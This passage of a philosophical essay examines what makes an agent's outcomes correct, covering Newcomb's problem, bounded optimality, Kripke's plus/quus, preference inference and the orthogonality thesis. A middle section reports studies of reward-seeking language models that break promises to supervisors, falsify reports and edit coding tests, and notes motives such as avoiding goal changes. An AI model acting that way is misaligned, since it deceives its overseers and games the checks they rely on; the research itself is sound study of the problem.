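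Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks the dispute is about what to test. If we hold everything else fixed and vary only the act, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we vary the theory the player follows, the predictions vary too, and theories that recommend one box do better. The same reasoning applies when both boxes are transparent, though a player who follows such a theory must then leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million. Leaving it doesn't make her richer, but the people who would leave it are the ones who tend to find the million.

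Lewis conceded that one-boxers and two-boxers had reached a standoff. He imagined a predictor who promises to leave the million for whichever choice is irrational by the evidential standard. Such an arrangement is impossible, because the promise of a million would make that choice rational by the same standard. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that anyone could expect to profit from an irrational choice.

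A tendency belongs to a way of choosing, not to a single act, so defining intelligence by tendencies means varying what Greene calls the theory. If the predictor responds to how players choose, one-boxers have the stronger tendency to get money. Causal decision theorists can accept this, since most of them agree that a player who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so. They can still say that a player who hasn't committed should take both. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer argue that the sign of rationality is how much wealth someone creates in the long run, not how much they have. On this view, taking both boxes creates $1,000 each time.

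### Limited time and computing power

Everyone in this debate assumes that the player can work out which action is best. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the traditional "economic man" also has this ability, because he knows all his options, foresees their consequences and can solve the resulting optimisation problem. Herbert Simon objected that real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. He studied satisficing, which means searching until an option reaches a preset "aspiration level" and then taking it.

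Suppose a tenant is looking for a flat. The quality of each flat is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes time and trouble equivalent to 2 points of quality. If she takes the first flat above 80, she will see five on average and end up with one worth about 90, or 80 after subtracting 10 points for the viewings. If she holds out for one above 95, her flat will be worth about 97.5, but she will need 20 viewings on average, which leaves only 57.5. An aspiration level of 80 is the best possible here, even though she will usually miss better flats she could have found by continuing.

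For most problems, finding the best aspiration level would itself take work. Russell and Subramanian deal with this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by changing what the standard of correctness applies to. They start with perfect rationality, which requires an agent at every moment to take the action with the highest expected utility given its information. No real agent can do this outside trivial environments, because calculating takes time. A chess program that searched every possibility would eventually find the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock.

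An agent could instead try to choose the best amount of thinking for each move. But working out how long to think also takes time, and can be harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking which program is best for a given machine:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Here M is the machine, 𝓛_M contains every program it can run, and V is the average utility that a program achieves across a range of environments E. A program that achieves the highest possible V is bounded-optimal. This standard is always achievable. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of chess programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules.

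In one example, an agent can choose an action using any of three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the agent then has to use the best answer it has. Running only the 7-second procedure gives it a 30% chance of finishing in time and an average value of 0.21. Running only the 5-second procedure gives it a 50% chance and an average of 0.25, and no combination of the three does better.

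When the deadline happens to come after nine seconds, the agent does worse than it would have with the slowest procedure. This isn't a flaw in its program, because no program could predict when the deadline would arrive. Similarly, a sensible rescue team isn't at fault for losing one miner.

Bounded optimality isn't the same as intelligence. A thermostat may run the best program that its circuit allows, while a supercomputer runs the second-best program for its hardware. Only the thermostat is bounded-optimal, but nobody would call it the more intelligent. Bounded optimality depends on whether a better program exists for the same machine, whereas a tendency toward correct outcomes is closer to V, the average value of what the agent achieves. The nine miners that the cautious rescue team saves each time count toward V, which doesn't require every action to be the best one.

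Calculating V requires specifying the machine, the range of environments and the utility function. Environments that contain predictors need particular care, because Russell and Subramanian's definitions, like Legg and Hutter's measure, assume that environments respond only to an agent's actions. If an environment can also respond to the agent's program, as Newcomb's predictor may, the best program can be one that takes only the closed box.

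In Russell and Subramanian's account, the utility function defines the designer's problem and needn't appear anywhere in the agent. They use the example of a machine that sorts mail by reading postcodes. It can run exactly the right program for getting letters into the right bins even if only its designers want the letters delivered.

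## What settles which goal an agent has

We can judge a mail-sorting machine by what its designers want, but Alice has no designer. If her preferences make the pineapple pizza a mistake, something must make it true that she has those preferences rather than others. Her friends have to infer her preferences from what she says and does, but more than one goal will fit any such record.

### Plus and quus

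In 1982 Saul Kripke published an argument that he had found in Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. A woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum, but says that she has always used "+" for a different function, called "quus":

$$x\ \text{quus}\ y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

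Every answer she has ever given fits quus as well as plus.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, her answer is correct only if 125 is the sum and she meant to calculate the sum. The sceptic disputes only what she meant. He doesn't doubt her memory, and he lets her cite anything she has ever done or thought. If she says that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, he asks what she meant by "counting", since she may have meant an operation that gives the same result as counting only when both heaps have fewer than 57 marbles.

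Kripke thought that anyone who sincerely believed this would be crazy, but he wanted to know which fact proves it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that the argument also applies to desires and intentions, since some events fulfil them and others don't. Suppose Alice has ordered pepperoni every week for years. Her orders fit the goal of eating pepperoni, but they also fit the goal of eating pepperoni until the end of this year and pineapple after that. If she has the second goal, ordering pepperoni in January will be a mistake.

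*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses the argument to criticize the view of meaning behind the training of large language models, because a finite record of how people have used a word can't determine what the word means. But people also learned "plus" from a finite number of examples, so the argument seems to apply to people as much as to the models.

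### Answers to the sceptic

The dispositional answer is that the woman means plus because of what she *would* say. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last week, she would have answered 125, which rules out quus. The main difficulty is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith is adding badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and she has calculated it correctly.

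Some defenders count only what people would say under normal conditions, such as when they aren't drunk or exhausted. But Smith might forget to carry even when she is sober and well rested. Calling conditions abnormal whenever she fails to give the sum would assume that she means addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up looking for a fact about the individual. We can say that someone means plus if her answers agree with the community's often enough and aren't bizarre when they differ. Smith is then an adder who makes mistakes, because nearly everyone else answers 38. But people can also use the sentence "Smith means plus" correctly or incorrectly. The community has used sentences like it only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can ask what determines the rule for using them. The communal answer is also less convincing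 for goals than for arithmetic, since everyone else wanting mushrooms doesn't make Alice wrong about what she wants.

Primitivists say that meaning plus is a basic fact, which nothing simpler explains. On their view, 28 is wrong simply because Smith means plus. Kripke called this desperate, because it leaves mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that settles the answers to infinitely many sums. The philosopher Paul Boghossian replies that Kripke never shows what is wrong with such states. He may be right, but primitivism gives little help in deciding whether a particular machine is failing at addition or succeeding at a different task.

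David Lewis suggested that some things are more natural to mean than others. Adding uses the same procedure for small and large numbers, while quadding switches procedure at 57, so quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". Naturalness seems the best reason for ignoring quus in practice, although Boghossian doubts that any single notion of it covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Preferring the more natural meaning also resembles Occam's razor, and what counts as simple depends on the reference machine.

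Smith is a harder case for this approach than quus. Her answers exactly fit the simple rule of adding each column and ignoring any carries. To describe her as trying to add, we need the rule for addition plus an account of where she goes wrong. It is simpler to say that she is trying to follow the no-carry rule and never makes a mistake.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a similar problem for machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person as a pair of functions: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and bias. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

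For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p\big(-(-R)\big)=p(R)=\pi$$

so if one pair is compatible with the behaviour, the pair with the opposite reward and the opposite planner is too. If p is perfect at getting what it wants, −p is perfectly bad at it.

Suppose that a shop offers Alice pepperoni or pineapple every evening, and she always takes pepperoni. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

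| Value of pepperoni | Value of pineapple | How she chooses | Her choice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Takes the better pizza | Always correct |
| −1 | 1 | Takes the worse pizza | Always incorrect |
| 0 | 0 | Takes pepperoni, whatever it is worth | As good as the alternative |

Over 100 evenings, Alice scores 100 out of a possible 100 on the first row and −100 on the second. If intelligence is a tendency toward correct outcomes, the same choices make her as intelligent as possible by the first row and as unintelligent as possible by the second.

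Watching her for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her won't help either if her answer counts as more behaviour. When she says that she loves pepperoni, someone who thinks she always takes the worse pizza can add that she always says the opposite of what would get her the better one.

Suppose a helper has to order for Alice without further assumptions. Ordering pepperoni loses 2 points if she secretly prefers pineapple, and ordering pineapple loses 2 if she doesn't. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average either way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, for any policy the helper follows, some possible reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss, which is the share the coin toss loses here.

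A preference for simplicity doesn't help here, though it is the usual way to resolve results like this and was the way to resolve the tie between agents under Legg and Hutter's measure. The reversed pair differs from the original by only two minus signs, and it isn't clear which pair has the extra signs. A program can search for the lowest cost as easily as for the highest reward, and on a reference machine built around costs, the reversed pair might have the shorter description.

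The simplest pairs may not include a sensible one. Any compatible pair generates the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. But we can turn the policy into a pair with almost no extra code, by saying that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that she wants to do exactly what she does. In the second case, Smith wants to write "28" when she writes it, so all her sums count as correct.

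A reasonable pair has to identify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of these people's preferences would have to separate what each item was worth to them from the effect of the digits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this always takes considerably more information than the behaviour alone. They can't prove it without a definition of "reasonable", but it fits the case of Smith.

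People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals and rationality that observation alone can't supply. An obvious candidate is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. That assumption would rule out the second row of the table, but we still wouldn't know whether Alice's third slice was a mistake.

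Even on the perfectly bad reading, Alice needs skill, because she has to be able to tell which option is worst to take it every time. Similarly, a student who gets all 100 questions wrong on a true-or-false test almost certainly knows the answers, since the chance of doing it by guessing is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. On either reading, someone who reliably wins or reliably loses at a difficult game has a great deal of skill. The readings differ on whether she is using it for or against her own goals.

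### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. To take this "intentional stance" toward a chess program, we assume that it wants to win, work out which moves would help, and expect it to play one of them. Predicting its moves this way is much easier than tracing its code. Dennett's view resembles Sutton's view that a system has a goal if we understand it better in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms.

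Dennett's method includes a normative assumption, because it involves predicting that a system will mostly do what serves its goals. Someone could predict a chess program's moves just as accurately by assuming that it wants to lose and is terrible at losing, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer the usual description, that it wants to win.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function U than by supposing that it acts at random. The agent might be more or less competent, so they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. They then use whichever of these behaviours predicts the agent best.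 For a single decision with n options, the measure is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \pi'(D)-\ln\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where D is the option the agent takes, π is its real policy, and π′ ranges over the candidate behaviours. This is the logarithmic scoring rule for forecasts again, minus the mark that a uniform guess would get.

In their main example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, for an average mark of −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, if the mouse always went toward the cheese, and 0 if it chose a side at random.

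A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of obtaining cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest giving a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance. That would distinguish the two mice, but it assumes that agents do better than chance at their real goals.

An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can also use the measure, by trying many utility functions and keeping the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal area and avoid a cliff. As they enlarged the area from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the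 nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its route better. An observer using this method would therefore have inferred a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimising.

The result also depends on what the utility functions can be about. If they can be about the agent's own actions, every agent that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. The same problem arises when we explain Smith's answer by saying he wanted to write "28". MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as where the mouse ends up, and describe the score as the evidence those variables provide.

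In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections don't seem serious. One is that if there is no cheese in the maze, every mouse is equally directed toward cheese, because wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. But the measure gives every mouse a score of 0, which is reasonable if it measures evidence.

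Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. We could distinguish some of these goals by experiment, such as by swapping the cheese for a different piece, or feeding the mouse first, and seeing whether it still runs. But any finite set of experiments leaves some descriptions that fit equally well, as Kripke's sceptic would expect. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

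This conclusion allows more objectivity than their title suggests. Once we have chosen the variables and the candidate goals, how well each goal predicts the mouse's behavior is a matter of fact, and most candidates predict it badly. If we assume the mouse does better than chance at reaching its goal, a mouse that always runs toward the cheese isn't trying to reach the opposite wall. The choice remains open among goals that make the same predictions about everything the mouse has done so far.

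Looking inside the agent gives us more evidence, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only behaviour. If a program stores a table of numbers and a search routine, an engineer can check whether the routine picks the highest number or the lowest. If it picks the lowest, she'll call the numbers costs rather than rewards that the program is choosing to minimize. Even with the code in front of her, she is assuming that the program is trying to achieve what it steers toward.

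### Measuring intelligence before goals

In 2025 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to judge an agent's intelligence before knowing its goal. We usually fix the goal first and then ask how well the agent achieves it, so an agent that makes paperclips seems unintelligent if we assume its goal is to make staples. Taylor suggested that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve "convergent instrumental goals", which are useful for almost any final goal. For example, an agent that wants a universe full of paperclips and one that wants a universe full of staples would both start by acquiring energy and materials, so we can see that both are effective before we know which goal each one has.

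After measuring intelligence, we can ask what else distinguishes the agents. Taylor proposes finding the changes to an agent that leave its intelligence the same and checking whether they look like changes of goal. Replacing paperclips with staples as the agent's goal would leave its intelligence the same, but making it dig a ditch and fill it in every morning would not, because that wastes energy it could have used.

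She illustrates this with an agent that assigns a value to each situation and moves toward the most valuable one it can reach. Suppose it is at a junction between two dead ends and will stay forever in whichever one it enters. If the left end is worth 3 and the right end 7, the junction must be worth 7, because the agent can go right. We can change the 3 and the 7 freely and still have a sensible agent, but if we change only the junction's value to 10, the values are inconsistent. The values of the dead ends therefore work like a goal, and the junction's value follows from them. In a network with loops, or in the brain of a mouse, it's much harder to tell which values are free to change.

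Taylor's proposal also gives us some reason to reject the perfectly bad reading. If an agent has shown it is good at getting energy and making plans, it would be odd if it always defeated its own purposes. This is still an assumption, since an agent perfectly bad at avoiding paperclips would collect exactly the same energy.

The measure works poorly for some agents. One that wants to die as quickly as possible won't accumulate anything, so it counts as unintelligent even if it pursues that goal cleverly. Taylor accepts this case as an exception. A system that only answers single questions has no use for energy or influence, so we can't use these resources to tell whether its wrong answers are deliberate. Calling something "useful for almost any goal" also requires weighting the possible goals, and different weightings could rank two agents differently, as different reference machines do.

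### Trained AI systems

For living things, we can also settle the matter by asking what a desire was selected for producing, as with Millikan's frog. A creature that always failed to get what it needed would have left no descendants. Training also selects, but it selects whatever scored well, which may not be what the designers intended. An AI system can therefore have three different candidates for its goal: what its designers intended, what training rewarded, and what the system now pursues.

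Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention an agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Its behaviour in training fitted both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of running right, as the woman's past sums fitted both plus and quus, but here the designers could test which goal it had by moving the coin.

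It's harder to distinguish doing what the developers intend from doing whatever earns a high mark. During training, a grader, usually an automatic process, marks a language model's answers. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically. Further training can't separate them if both always get full marks.

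In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. They chose this example because it was striking, and a model's reasons aren't always so visible.

### Whose standard a model follows

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards one way of writing code and that users prefer another, while the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the users preferred, never how AI models behave,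 so that the models had no described behaviour to imitate.

Suppose the choice is between two ways of building a list in the programming language Python: a compact "comprehension" or a longer loop. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader prefers it})-\text{rate}(\text{grader opposes it})$$

where "rate" is how often the model writes comprehensions, and the users' preference is always the opposite of the grader's. If a model writes them 90% of the time when it believes that the grader likes them and users don't, and 20% of the time when it believes the reverse, the gap is 70 percentage points. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap.

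Changing only the belief about the grader wouldn't have been enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes this kind of inference in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, decided that the leadership must support the law, and started using them.

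To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. It also worked on most of the other tasks, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Still, the method has not been shown to work equally well for every party.

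They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest. When the grader wasn't involved, as when users disagreed with OpenAI's leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that the later model had merely turned against its developers, because such a model would also have sided with users against the leadership.

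The most striking results concern honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the shares of attempts in which each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
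|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed otherwise. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

Training a model to cheat on coding tests also increased the gap. Redwood Research, another safety group, had rewarded two models for passing the tests by any means, and both learned to edit them. The average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The smaller increase matches Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had taken to cheating less thoroughly.

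The results are good evidence that these models often follow the grader's standard when it conflicts with the other standards tested. They are weaker evidence about training in general, because the o3 results come from one run and mostly from short programming tasks. The training on invented documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. The method compares only the parties the researchers thought to include. A model might give more weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its behaviour, than to the grader or the leadership.

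When the late version of o3 breaks its promise and finishes the task, it acts correctly by the grader's standard as it understands it, but incorrectly by the leadership's. Someone who measures intelligence by the developers' intentions could say that the model got worse at this task during training, while someone who measures it by what the model seems to pursue could say that it got better at working out what would earn a high mark and doing it. These verdicts don't conflict as long as each person says whose goal they are using. Calling the model unintelligent because it broke the promise would judge it by a goal it doesn't seem to have, like calling the paperclip maker stupid for not making staples.

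The experiment doesn't show why the model follows the grader. It might value a high mark for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. These motives may all lead to the same behaviour while a grader is watching and can still affect the model. Once the grader can no longer affect it, a model that followed the grader only to avoid being changed has no reason to continue.

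## Whether a goal can itself be correct

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a story about a species that cares above all about making pebble heaps of the correct size. The pebble-sorters accept heaps of 23 or 29 and scatter heaps of 8, though they can't explain why. A leader called Biko once made a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and his followers copied it, but over the centuries educated pebble-sorters came to reject 91. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

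Yudkowsky leaves readers to notice that the heaps the pebble-sorters settle on all have a prime number of pebbles, so nobody can divide one into equal smaller heaps of two or more pebbles each. Biko's 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher was displaying the factors of 1,957, which is 19 × 103.

Asking whether the heaps are "really" correct raises three questions. The first is whether 91 is prime, which is a matter of arithmetic and doesn't depend on what Biko thought. The second is about language, and asks whether the pebble-sorters' word "correct" tracks prime numbers. It seems to, because they give up a heap when someone shows them its factors. Their history also fits other rules, as a history of sums fits quus, but primes are the natural reading. The third is whether anyone else should care. A human who learns that 91 isn't prime gains a true belief but no reason to knock over a heap of 91.

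In the story, a group called the Heap Relativists thinks that opinions about heaps have only drifted at random. If the correct heaps are the prime ones, the Relativists are wrong, since the pebble-sorters have become better at recognising prime heaps. But most of the other pebble-sorters, who are about to build AI, make a mistake about motivation. They assume that a powerful enough mind would see which heaps were correct and want to build those. They think that even if Biko had built a machine whose utility function rewarded heaps of 91, it would have rewritten the function once it was clever enough.

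As one reader commented, a superintelligent machine would easily see that the pebble-sorters were talking about primes. But this would stop it from building incorrect heaps only if its goal were to build whatever heaps the pebble-sorters call correct. Such a machine would stop building heaps of 91 as soon as it understood what they meant by "correct". Biko's machine would also know that 91 is 7 × 13, and could predict exactly how the pebble-sorters would react, but it would go on building heaps of 91. The two machines would come to share the same beliefs, as capable minds generally should, but would still build different heaps.

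### Disagreeing or talking past each other

Suppose a human visitor tells the pebble-sorters that 91 is a good number of pebbles. If "correct" in their language means "prime", she isn't contradicting them. Yudkowsky takes a similar view in later essays. Humans and pebble-sorters care about different things, but they needn't disagree about any fact.

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, against realists who thought that "good" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word, much as "water" refers to H2O. Hilary Putnam had earlier imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where people use "water" for a different chemical that looks and tastes the same. Once we know that they use the word this way, we have no reason to argue with them about what water is.

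On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame one another, but a different property regulates their use of the words. Suppose our judgments ultimately respond to how much well-being an action produces, and theirs to whether it follows certain rules. We say that it's right to break a promise if doing so saves five lives, and they say it's wrong. If "right" worked like "water", both statements could be true, and the argument should end when someone explains the two meanings. Horgan and Timmons think the argument would clearly go on, because the two groups still disagree about whether to break the promise.

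The pebble-sorters may use "correct" just to name a kind of heap, but their word "justified" is harder to explain that way. They hold that sorting pebbles is the only justified reason to eat, and a human who eats for enjoyment does seem to disagree. If the two species shared a quarry, they could agree on which heaps were prime and how many houses the stone would build, and still have to decide what to do with the stone. But a conflict about what to do, like one between two opposing generals, doesn't prove that one side has a false belief.

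### The orthogonality thesis

Biko's machine would combine great intelligence with a goal that almost everyone finds pointless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis, picturing intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph at right angles. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. An AI with any amount of this skill could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible.

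Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would study whatever science was useful, build factories and keep themselves fed. If someone who wants the money can do this planning, there seems to be no reason why something that wants the paperclips themselves couldn't do it too.

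Stuart Armstrong argues in *General purpose intelligence* that a highly intelligent agent could have more or less any goal. He concedes that the thesis is false if we take it literally, because an agent that wants to be an idiot won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Leaving such goals aside, someone who denies the thesis has to name a goal that no efficient machine could pursue, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to design one. Armstrong also imagines giving the goal to something like AIXI, with unlimited computing power, and asking it to design a machine that would serve the goal in our world. If it could, such a machine is possible. This argument shows only that some machine would be the best available for the goal. We need the paperclip example, or something like it, to make it plausible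 that the best machine would be highly intelligent.

The orthogonality thesis has stronger and weaker readings, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for conflating them. If 99% of the highly intelligent systems that developers ever build had goals that suit people, and only half of the less intelligent ones did, intelligence and goals would be strongly correlated, but an intelligent system could still have a terrible goal. We can learn almost nothing about how likely something is from an argument that it is possible. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent system a particular goal. He also expects simple goals such as counting sand to be easier to build than human ones, which is a claim about likelihood and needs its own evidence.

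Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis holds that building an agent to pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. This is stronger than saying that such agents are possible, but weaker than saying that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. It would be false if, for example, an agent built to make paperclips had to be kept slightly less intelligent so that it wouldn't notice that paperclips are pointless.

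Whether paperclips *are* pointless is a separate question. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if there were a correct final goal, because intelligent agents might ignore that goal, as Biko's machine ignores primes.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

Realists about goals think that some final goals are better than others, whatever anyone wants. Derek Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he suffers and minds it as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the days of the week are only a convention.

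Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. The man could still be excellent at planning, including at scheduling his pain for Tuesdays. If he is still making a mistake, there must be a standard for final goals that doesn't come from what he wants. Bostrom takes no side on this. He says only that the man needn't be unintelligent in the sense used by the orthogonality thesis.

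Parfit's example may not show that a preference can be irrational in itself. Every Tuesday, the man will wish that he had chosen differently on Monday, so his preferences at one time conflict with his preferences at another. Some of our sense that he is irrational could come from this conflict. It's harder to find the same fault in a machine whose goal is always to make paperclips.

Evolution gives a more general reason for doubt. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines them. Sharon Street developed one of the best-known versions in 2006. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and this would have happened whatever the objective truth about the value of children. So if our values match the objective truth, the match looks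 like a coincidence.

Realists can reply that evolution also gave people a general ability to reason, which they have used to learn far more than survival required, for example in mathematics. But mathematical reasoning could build on accurate beliefs about small numbers, which selection favoured because mistakes about them can be fatal. Someone who sees two lions enter a cave and one come out is in danger if they think the cave is empty. It's unclear why selection would have favoured accurate beliefs about objective value in the same way. Perhaps the experience of pain is enough to show that pain is bad, even if selection didn't favour such beliefs. Even if it isn't, the debunking argument only casts doubt on our ability to find out which goals are correct. There could still be correct goals that nobody can recognise.

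### Values that condemn one another

Street's own view is a form of constructivism, on which the standard for an agent's goals comes from the agent's other values and the facts. Goals can still be mistaken on this view. Suppose Alice wants revenge on Bob for its own sake, but also cares about fairness, their mutual friends and not becoming a bitter person. If nearly everything else she values counts against revenge, then revenge is a mistake for her, even if she never notices. Similarly, Biko's followers wanted correct heaps but wrongly believed that 91 was correct, so their own values gave them a reason to scatter their heaps.

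The hardest case for this view is the ideally coherent Caligula, a character Street takes from Allan Gibbard. Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, and none of his other values count against torture. According to Street's theory, he has most reason to torture people. Street accepts this conclusion, though many philosophers regard it as a refutation of her theory. Real people are almost never like this, and the historical emperor probably had some values that condemned his cruelty. Everyone else also has excellent reasons, from their own values, to stop Caligula.

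Realists won't be satisfied, because they think something is wrong with Caligula's goal as well as with its effects on his victims. Street can call him cruel and dangerous, but she can't say he is failing by any standard that applies to him. It's not obvious how much this omission matters, because if he is as coherent as the example requires, telling him he has made a mistake won't change what he does.

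A coherent paperclip maker is in the same position as Caligula. By the constructivist standard, the correct outcome for it is the one with the most paperclips.

### Agents and shmagents

Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman look for standards that apply to Caligula simply because he acts. Their approach is called constitutivism, because the standards are part of what constitutes an agent. Korsgaard gives the example of a house that lets in the rain. It is a bad house, whatever its owner likes, because shelter is part of what makes something a house. She thinks that to act at all, a person has to bring her impulses together under principles, and that this eventually commits her to valuing other people's humanity as well as her own. Velleman's standard is less demanding. He thinks action aims at making sense of oneself, so people tend to do what they can understand themselves as doing.

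In 2006 David Enoch objected that Caligula, if told he was failing by the standards of agency, could answer that he didn't mind being a "shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim agents must have. It can still plan and torture people.

Constitutivists reply that nobody can opt out in this way, because anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for reasons, which is something agents do. Enoch doesn't think this helps. If kidnappers made someone play chess and she couldn't quit, she still might have no reason to try to win.

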